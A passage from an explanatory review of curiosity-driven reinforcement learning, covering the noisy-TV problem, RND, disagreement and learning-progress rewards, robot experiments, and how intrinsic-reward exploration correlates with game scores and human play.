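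These cases also differ from goal misgeneralisation, another way an agent can end up pursuing something its designers didn't want. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system whose abilities carry over to new situations but whose goal does not carry over as intended. This can happen even if the designers chose the right reward. The Pong agent, by contrast, preferred rallies in the same game it had trained on, and its reward had favoured them from the start.

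It is therefore misleading to say that the curious agent cheated at Pong. A high score in Breakout or Bowling is compatible with several objectives, and testing on more games of the same kind won't help distinguish them. To find out what an agent has learned to pursue, a researcher needs a game in which the likely objectives require different actions. The researcher also has to look at how the agent plays, because even in Pong the score alone would have shown only that the agent had stopped improving.

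## When the unpredictable thing is noise

In most of the games, new places and large prediction errors occurred together, so it is unclear whether the agents were drawn to new content or to error of any kind. Noise makes it possible to distinguish these explanations, because static on a television is unpredictable but contains nothing to discover.

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

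- **Too little data:** the model has trained on few similar examples.
- **Randomness:** the outcome depends on chance.
- **An inadequate model:** the model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task.
- **Imperfect learning:** training fails to find the best predictions the model could make.

Part of the prediction error shrinks as the agent gains experience, so only that part tracks novelty. But the curiosity reward is the total error, including the part caused by noise.

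Outcomes that aren't random but are very hard to predict can cause the same trouble. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but where each one will end up is so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else.

### Why noise beats a new room

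Suppose a television shows +1 or −1 at random, with equal chances. If the model predicts m, its squared error is (1 − m)² half the time and (1 + m)² the other half, which averages 1 + m². The best prediction is therefore 0, which gives an error of 1 on every viewing. In the corridor example, the error in a room was 1/n on the nth visit, so from the second visit on, the agent gets less reward from the room than from the television, and by the hundredth visit it gets only 0.01.

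The agent could still leave the television to look for new rooms, but only if the rooms were very surprising. Suppose the television gives a reward of 1 per step, while each new room takes 10 steps to reach and gives a reward only on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching television forever is worth 100, and an endless supply of new rooms is worth more only if each gives a reward above about 10.5. Rescaling the rewards, as the 2018 studies did, doesn't help because it multiplies the value of both options by the same factor.

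More training can't solve this either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which leaves the display dark afterwards, or it can keep the display on and watch digits and random colours. The agent already knows the probabilities of the colours, so it can't learn anything from the display.

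The agent's reward is the surprise of each observation, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave it. Each look at the active display earns one bit on average because the display shows one of two equally likely colours at random, while a dark display earns nothing. Viteri and colleagues show that every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor. The agent already predicts as well as its evidence allows, so the fault is in the reward rather than the training.

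### The television in the maze

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the problem with a television. They used a 3D maze of nine rooms, built with the Unity game engine, and started the agent in the room farthest from the goal. At each step, the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time.

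The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with features learned by predicting the agent's action. In some long runs, the agents still eventually reached the goal consistently.

These agents were rewarded for reaching the goal as well as for curiosity. Before an agent first reaches the goal, curiosity is its only source of reward, so the slow start is good evidence that the television distracted it. The later recovery could be due to the goal reward, so it doesn't show that an agent trained on curiosity alone would eventually lose interest in the television.

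The action-prediction features were supposed to leave out irrelevant things, but they probably failed here because the agent controlled the television. A sudden change of picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training a network to guess the action favors features that include the picture. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta acknowledge that these features can handle noise in the surroundings but fail when the agent itself produces it.

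### Back and forth between two rooms

Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen this effect in their games. Two months later, a similar but unplanned trap appeared in Montezuma's Revenge.

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues compared RND with a reward for errors in predicting the next screen. They kept the rest of the method the same, and both agents also received the game score. They used sticky actions, which means the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. This stops an agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

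By the end of training, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen was moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it was impossible to know whether one more step would take the character across.

The boundary probably attracted the agent because chance made a much larger difference to the screen there. Suppose the agent has been moving left and now chooses right. The character moves right with probability 0.75 and left with probability 0.25. If the features of the two possible screens are a squared distance D apart, the best prediction lies between them and has an average squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 × D, or about 0.19D. In the middle of a room, the two screens differ only in the character's position, so D might be 1. At the boundary they show different rooms, so D might be 100, which makes the reward 100 times as large. Repeating an action gives the same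 result either way, so the agent gets this reward only when it changes direction, which it does often by walking back and forth.

The behaviour was costly, as the average final scores show:

| Game | Score reward only | Score and next-screen error | Score and RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

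In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with next-screen curiosity scored far lower than an agent with no curiosity. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and Private Eye. But the same reward helped greatly in Venture, so sticky actions don't make it fail in every game. The paper is inconsistent about which type of policy network produced the results, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The August study doesn't list sticky actions among its Atari settings, which may be why no such trap appeared. OpenAI also writes that the researchers had expected curiosity to work in Montezuma's Revenge because the game is largely deterministic. Repeating the 48-game comparison with sticky actions and no score reward would show how much of the original success depended on predictable controls.

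The evidence so far indicates that the forward-model agents sought prediction error of any kind. They explored when new content was the largest source of error they could reach, as it usually was in games with little randomness. Good game design can therefore lead a prediction-error agent through a game only if nothing along the way is more unpredictable than the next room. In Montezuma's Revenge, the next-screen agent and the RND agent had the same keys, doors and rooms to find, but only the RND agent kept exploring.

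### Rewarding improvement or disagreement

One solution, from Schmidhuber, is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning the reduction in its model's error. In a room where the model's error is 1/n on the nth visit, the reward after that visit is 1/n − 1/(n + 1). For the television, the error stays at 1 once the model has learned to predict 0, so the agent gets no further reward.

| Visit | Room: error | Room: improvement | Television: error | Television: improvement |
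|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent with this reward looks for things it is getting better at predicting. It ignores noise, but also anything too hard for its model to learn.

Measuring the improvement is difficult. The simplest way is to train the model on an observation and check how much its error on that observation falls. Suppose the television shows +1 and training moves the prediction from 0 to 0.1. The squared error on that picture falls from 1 to 0.81, which looks like progress although the model has learned nothing useful. Testing on a fresh picture would avoid this, but an agent can rarely return to the same situation to get one.

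Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta instead rewarded disagreement among five forward models, each trained from different starting weights on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the five predictions, so it doesn't depend on what happens next. In an unfamiliar room, the models might predict 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, −0.5 and −0.9, which gives a reward of about 0.38. After training on enough television, all five predict roughly 0, so the reward is close to zero even though each prediction is still wrong by about 1 every time.

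Disagreement about the bunch of keys can also fade if all five models converge on the same poor prediction. The agent then stops playing with keys it still can't predict well, which may be the right choice if its models can't learn any more from them.

Pathak and colleagues also trained the disagreement agent on Atari games without the score as a reward. It did as well as or slightly better than earlier curiosity agents in most of the games they tested. Removing the reward for noise therefore didn't hurt performance much in games with little noise.

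Rewarding an agent for learning can also cause problems. Viteri and colleagues show that, under some rewards for changes in its beliefs, an agent can get more reward by learning less in several stages than by getting all the information at once.

### Whether RND is immune

OpenAI claims that RND is "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This depends on the fixed network always giving the same output for the same screen, and on the predictor being suitably designed to copy it. The RND paper claims only that the method avoids two of the four sources of error, randomness and an inadequate model.

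A television with ten channels is like the repeated coin tosses, because all the pictures soon become familiar and RND's reward fades. The reward also fades with sticky actions, which only make it uncertain which of two familiar screens will follow. Static is different because almost every picture is new. A screen of just 200 black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10⁶⁰. The predictor's error will be low only if it learns to match the fixed network's output on static it has never seen.

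Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested this in a 30 by 30 grid with no extrinsic reward. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and moved for 35,000 steps as a model learned to predict the pattern from the cell's position. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's average error on the half it could learn, over five runs per method.

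| What guided the agent | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 1.86 |

A model that has learned nothing and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agents rewarded for prediction error and for RND on the patterns therefore taught their models almost nothing about the learnable half, because the agents spent nearly all their time in the noise.

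RND did much better when it received the agent's position instead of the pattern, because the position contained no noise. An Atari agent sees only the screen, so it can't use this fix. RND is therefore immune to uncertainty about which familiar observation comes next, but not to noise that keeps producing unfamiliar ones.

The best method in the table subtracts an estimate of the noise from the error. A second network, the critic, learns how much error usually remains in a cell after training, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that level. On static, the error soon matches the estimate and the reward disappears. In the last 5,000 steps, this agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 53% for RND on positions and 43% for random moves.

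The visit-count reward depends only on how often the agent has been in a cell, so noise can't attract the agent, yet an agent trained on this reward did much worse than random play. Something besides the noise must have affected the scores, perhaps the way the policy learned from a reward that kept changing. Random play was also hard to beat, because the grid had no walls and an agent could easily wander into the learnable half.

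RND can also give almost no reward for new places, because the predictor sometimes copies the fixed network too well on unfamiliar inputs. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) analyses this problem, proposes a fixed network whose outputs vary more sharply between different inputs, and reports better detection of novelty.

### Other tests of noise-robust curiosity

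Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, had the forward model predict its own noise. For each prediction, the model also gives a variance v, and training minimises

error²/(2v) + (log v)/2

A large v lowers the penalty for errors, but the second term penalises it, so the model can't simply label everything as noise. For the television, where the squared error is always 1, the best choice is v = 1. The agent's reward is the squared error minus v, so it gets zero reward for watching the television. But a model with few examples may mistake an unfamiliar room for a noisy one.

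Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the agents in small grid worlds of four and six rooms, which contained a goal reward and a television that the agents' actions could trigger. Only the agents that subtracted the noise explored much of the map.

Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to learning progress in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They compared the current model's error on a new observation with a second network's estimate of what the error would have been before the latest update. Because the model hasn't yet trained on the new observation, the comparison avoids the false progress in the television example.

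Hou and colleagues tested the method without extrinsic reward in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit, using ten runs for each condition. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The learning-progress agent visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both noisy versions. Its reported average over all three versions implies that it visited about 1,269 without noise. Noise shouldn't help exploration, so the higher counts may reflect variation between runs.

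The researchers also tested agents on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with three reward points placed at random. In the noisy version, an extra control let the agent freeze the car and replace its position and speed readings with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent reached over five runs.

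| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in action-prediction features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The action-prediction features from 2017 lost the most, as we would expect if they fail when the agent produces the noise. Disagreement still did fairly well with noise, and the difference between it and learning progress was smaller than the variation among the learning-progress runs. Subtracting the predicted variance did badly even without noise, so its success in the grid worlds may not carry over to other tasks.

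The percentages overstate how much noise attracted the agents, because the extra control also stopped the car. An agent that used the control by accident half the time would lose half its moves, whatever its reward. Hou and colleagues don't report results for a random agent, which would have shown how much the lost moves alone reduce coverage.

Finding features that exclude noise is still an unsolved problem, according to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026). Existing features remain vulnerable to noise that the agent's own actions produce, and they work poorly when the agent needs a long memory to know what situation it is in.

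## Whether the match holds outside games made for people

If curious agents score well because designers place new things along the path to progress, the match should weaken where nobody has arranged the content. Simulated robots come close to this case. An arm beside two cubes, for example, obeys physics but has no levels, points or last screen. The Ant and the juggler of 2018 were early examples, though Burda and colleagues measured little about them.

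Without a score, it's less clear what curiosity should match. Researchers can ask whether the agent's behaviour is organised at all and whether it accomplishes a task that a person would name. Behaviour could easily be organised without accomplishing any such task.

### A robot arm and two cubes

Groth and colleagues also trained a simulated arm on prediction error alone. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and it worked over a bin with slanted walls that held a red cube and a blue cube. Each of its 100,000 episodes lasted 20 seconds, for a total of about 23 days of simulated time. Their humanoid had first learned to balance because tilting too far ended the episode, but nothing the arm did could end an episode early, so avoiding an early end can't explain what it learned.

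The 2018 agents used each batch of play for one round of training and then discarded it. Groth and colleagues stored past experience and trained on it repeatedly. They sampled stored episodes, gave each step a reward equal to the forward model's current error (scaled and capped), and then trained the forward model on the same steps. The policy learned from these rewards a little later, by which time they were slightly out of date. Groth and colleagues expected this to produce more varied behaviour, but they didn't compare it with the 2018 method.

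Both robots went through a long series of behaviours:

| Episode, roughly | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pushes both cubes around, then up the slanted walls | Learns to balance, then stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 15,000 | Favours the red cube and begins to lift it | Still stumbling |
| 25,000–30,000 | Picks up a cube without using the walls | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
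| 40,000 | Carries cubes a long way, at a lower height | Stands on one foot, catches itself when falling backwards, and learns to sit down |
| 55,000 | Still handling cubes | Returns to walking, with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Repeats earlier balancing with variations, such as bending its knees |
| 80,000 | Starts to move both cubes at once | Still varying earlier skills |

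Each column describes a single run, and Groth and colleagues identified these behaviours by watching.

The researchers saved the arm's policy every 100 episodes and tested each copy 20 times on reaching and lifting each cube, but never gave the curious agent these scores as reward. The agent kept lifting the red cube from about episode 20,000 to 35,000. If a designer had awarded points for lifting that cube, the agent's score would have risen and later fallen. If the points had been for balancing a cube on its corner, the agent would have appeared to fail for more than half of its training.

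The fading of the arm's lifting skill resembles the unused keys in Montezuma's Revenge. In Mario, the layout of a level keeps old skills in use, such as jumping the first pit. In the bin, lifting the red cube led to nothing further, so the arm kept only as much of the skill as its next activity needed. This suggests a narrower role for game design than the original conjecture gave it. Curiosity can produce skills without a designer, but an agent may keep them because of the order of a game's levels.

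The bin was still partly a designed environment, however. Its slanted walls helped the arm pick up cubes before it could do so unaided. The forward model also received a list of 72 numbers instead of a picture, and 48 of them described the cubes, though some of these, such as a cube's size, never change. By a count of the listed features, moving the arm alone can change 30 numbers, moving one cube as well can change 43, and moving both can change 56. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting these numbers has a reason to touch the cubes, partly because the researchers included so many numbers about them.

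### Saved policies as a starting point for lifting

Since the final policy no longer does most of what the agent once learned, Groth and colleagues tried reusing earlier policies. They trained a new agent to lift the red cube, this time with a reward for lifting it. The new agent could use five saved curiosity policies, which stayed fixed while it learned its own policy from scratch.

They drew the five policies at random from a single period, which was either the first, second or third 10,000 episodes. Policies from the two later periods sped up learning considerably. The new agent learned about as fast as one with a hand-designed curriculum, which received extra rewards for reaching and moving the red cube. The comparison used five runs for each condition.

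This is good evidence that behaviour learned from curiosity can be useful for a task, but the test was easy. The arm already favoured the red cube, and the latest group of policies came from a period when it could already lift that cube. The 30,000 episodes of curiosity also took about a week of simulated movement, while the curriculum required a person to write two extra rewards. Testing the saved policies on a task the arm had never done, such as stacking the cubes, would show how far the benefit extends.

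### Objects in an otherwise empty room

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated room, 10 metres square, with one or two objects such as cones and cylinders. The agent saw only images, so it had no list of cube positions to draw it towards objects. It could move, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres. It received no task reward.

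The curiosity reward differed from the one in the large-scale study. One network inferred each action from the images before and after it. A second network predicted the first network's error over the coming steps, and the agent favoured actions with a high predicted error.

At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the guesses soon became accurate. Then the agent turned to the objects, and the error rose again. By the end it had an object within reach in about 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that moved at random. With two objects in the room, it went on to bring them together and act on both. This last stage appeared only when the second network looked far enough ahead, with a horizon of 40 steps but not 5.

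The agent's interest in objects may again owe something to how the researchers set up the prediction. Each action had two numbers for the agent's own movement and six more for its push on each object. Haber and colleagues explain in a shorter account of the work, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), that they set the six numbers to zero whenever the object was out of reach, because the push then had no effect. The network therefore had two uncertain numbers to predict when the agent was alone, eight when it was near one object, and fourteen when it was near two, so there was more room for error when more objects were within reach.

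Two of their comparisons fit this reading. An agent whose image-processing layers stayed random, and so learned little about what objects look like, still spent 47.9% of frames with an object. Another agent, like the 2017 Mario agent, sought errors in predicting the features of the next image. It had an object within reach in 12.8% of frames, about 30 times the random rate, but never learned to gather two. Curiosity of the 2017 kind therefore does lead an agent to objects, but 12.8% is a better estimate of how strongly it does so than the better-known 60%.

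Some of the attraction could also have come from things the agent could never learn, a problem Haber and colleagues point out themselves. If the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so no network can work out the force from the images. The agent still learned something from its play. When Haber and colleagues used its image features to sort objects into 16 shapes, 28.5% were sorted correctly, compared with 12.3% using features learned from random movement and about 6% expected from guessing.

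### Exploring first and hearing the task later

A curious robot might do badly at a task while it explores but still learn what it needs for the task. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this on 20 tasks with simulated bodies, such as walking, hopping and swinging a pole. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explored without task reward. Its reward was instead the disagreement among five predictors. It learned a model of the world from images and used it to imagine where its actions might lead, so it could seek out places it expected to be new before it had visited them.

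Sekar and colleagues gave the agent a task only after it had explored. In one test, they used the task's reward to score the experience the agent had already stored. The agent then learned a policy for the task inside its model of the world, with no further practice in the environment. Across the tasks, it performed nearly as well as an agent that had received the task reward from the start.

In another test, Sekar and colleagues let the agent explore for 1,000 episodes and then gave it 100 to 150 episodes with the reward. They write that it could earn task reward only "coincidentally" while exploring, and they report a big jump in performance once the task was known. Exploring gave the agent useful experience for the task but mostly didn't accomplish it. In Mario, by contrast, exploring the level and getting through it took much the same behaviour.

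An agent that knows its task in advance can learn too narrowly. Sekar and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on four tasks for a simulated cheetah: running forwards, running backwards, and flipping in each direction. The agent trained to run forwards did that well, but its experience was about as useful for learning the other three tasks as random movement. Plan2Explore's experience was enough to learn all four. A weak match with any single task can therefore be an advantage when the later task is unknown.

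Groth and colleagues write that their arm did not fall into "extreme behaviours like spinning motions", which they say appeared in Sekar and colleagues' experiments with Plan2Explore. Spinning would make sense as a quick way to reach unfamiliar positions, especially for a body with no objects nearby. But Plan2Explore was rewarded for disagreement, while the arm was rewarded for prediction error, so the difference can't be attributed to the cubes alone.

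### A benchmark for pretraining without reward

In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) tested the value of reward-free exploration by comparing eight intrinsic rewards, including forward-model error, disagreement and RND, under the same rules. They used a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm, with four tasks for each. An agent first trained for up to 2 million steps on an intrinsic reward alone, then had 100,000 steps with the task reward to adapt. They did ten runs for each intrinsic reward.

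Their detailed results include a short version, with only 100,000 steps of pretraining and with joint positions and speeds as input instead of images. Averaging the four tasks for each robot gives:

| Robot | No pretraining | Forward-model error | Disagreement | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 628 | 667 | 711 | 706 |
| Four-legged robot | 254 | 265 | 286 | 315 |
| Arm | 100 | 146 | 145 | 148 |

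Pretraining helped the arm a good deal and the legged robots less. For forward-model error, the legged robots gained about 5%, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The pretrained agents also had twice as much experience when tested.

Across the full benchmark, Laskin and colleagues counted a task as solved if an agent's 100,000 steps brought it to the level an ordinary agent reaches after 2 million steps with the reward. The best methods reached 40% to 70% of that level. With joint positions and speeds as input, an untrained starting policy was competitive with most of the pretrained ones. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining either failed to improve the results or made them worse.

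The example of the arm and its cubes suggests a reason for that last result, which is that curiosity may not steadily build general skill. A policy saved at the end of pretraining contains whatever behaviour the reward favoured at that moment, which may be further from walking than what the agent was doing a million steps earlier. Laskin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they suggest that better ways of adapting the agent might solve part of the problem. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) also starts from the observation that the reward keeps changing, and describes a later method that treats some exploratory behaviours as worth keeping for the new task.

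Scores have risen since the low results of 2021. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports 93.59% on the image-based version, using agents that learn a model of the world while exploring and then plan with it. This agrees with Plan2Explore's results. Reward-free exploration became much more useful for tasks once the agent kept its model of the world as well as its policy.

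### Measuring the match directly

Researchers chose the tasks in all of these robot studies, so the results can't give a general figure for how closely curiosity and progress are related. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tried to measure this relation in three Atari games and in Minecraft, a 3D world of blocks where players can dig, build or wander freely. The Minecraft task was to collect wood.

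They recorded seven agents in each Atari game, for 100 million frames each. Two were trivial: one acted at random and one did nothing. One learned from the score, two from curiosity alone, and two from both. In Minecraft, they left out the two agents with forward-model curiosity and recorded only 12 million frames each. The table gives the average task reward over each recording, which is comparable only within a row:

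| Environment | Random | Forward-model curiosity only | RND only | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.0071 | 0.0695 | 0.0786 | 0.0576 |
| Seaquest | 0.1546 | 0.1789 | 0.1424 | 0.7638 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.2163 | 0.0003 |
| Minecraft | 0.0012 | Not run | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |

Curiosity again appears to do well in Breakout, where both curious agents beat the one trained on the score. The score-trained agent came from a different software package, which may account for some of the gap. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and rescues divers. Sharks and divers appear at random at the edges of the screen whatever the player does, so an agent can see surprising things without playing well. One curious agent barely beat random play, and the other did slightly worse.

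The Atari games also ran with sticky actions, which make the controls unreliable, and the forward-model agent still succeeded in Breakout. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent earned no reward, perhaps because it found a trap like the boundary between two rooms. Three games are too few to tell what the results would have been for the 48.

Minecraft, the only open world in the study, provides almost no evidence about the match. Rewards there were all low, which Matusch and colleagues attribute to the short recordings, and the differences are too small to interpret.

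### Correlations with score and with human play

Matusch and colleagues then calculated how varied each agent's screens had been over its lifetime. They shrank each screen to 8 by 8 cells with four levels of brightness, counted how often each simplified screen occurred, and computed the entropy of the counts. Entropy is zero when an agent sees only one screen and high when it sees many different screens about equally often, which is roughly what curiosity rewards encourage.

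Across all 26 pairs of agent and environment, entropy had a correlation of 0.54 with task reward, where 1 means that the two rise together perfectly and 0 means no linear relation. Similarity to human players was measured as the number of simplified screens that both the agent and the players saw, divided by the number that either saw. Entropy had a correlation of 0.89 with this similarity, and task reward had one of 0.67.

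These figures seem to support the design explanation. If designers lead curious people through a game, then agents that see a lot of different things should see much of what people see. But the agent that did nothing has a large effect on the results. It had the lowest score, the lowest variety and the lowest similarity to people everywhere, and a single point so far from the others can create a correlation. Repeating the calculation from the published averages without that agent gives quite different numbers:

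| Environment | Entropy and reward, all agents | Without the do-nothing agent | Entropy and human similarity, all agents | Without the do-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | about −0.2 | 0.89 | Too heavily rounded to calculate |

Each row has only four to six agents left, so the new figures aren't reliable either. Matusch and colleagues present the separate results for each game as exploratory. The strong correlation in Minecraft means little more than that an agent has to move to collect wood. Only Breakout still has a clear link between variety and score, and that link comes from the game's basic rules.

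An agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge well can get a high reward by repeating one good route, with only moderate variety, so the negative figures don't mean that curiosity lowers scores. Comparing a curiosity-only agent with random play avoids this problem. By that comparison, the results were good in Breakout, poor in Seaquest and mixed in Montezuma's Revenge.

The comparison with human players also has limits. The recordings of people were short, about 250,000 frames for each Atari game, and Matusch and colleagues didn't know what instructions the players had received. Someone told to get a high score will see different screens from someone told to look around. Still, in Seaquest, the agent trained only on the score overlapped with human players about half as much as the random agent did, which suggests that playing for points took it to a narrow part of the game that people seldom saw.

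An agent can also see the same screens as people without being curious in the way people are. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who wants to know how a story ends. Her curiosity is about one question and stops when she has the answer. She then goes back to the bookshop for a different book. The paper argues that existing forms of machine curiosity would not produce this full range of behaviour. A prediction-error agent isn't looking for the answer to a particular question, so its curiosity can't end with finding one.

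Matusch and colleagues call the score of a curiosity-only agent "co-incidental task reward". They think it works as a measure in linear environments such as Mario but may fail where many tasks are possible. In Minecraft, for example, a player who digs a tunnel and ignores the trees collects no wood but may have explored very well. A fairer test in an open world would score the agent on many tasks that people wrote before seeing it play, and compare it with random play on each one.
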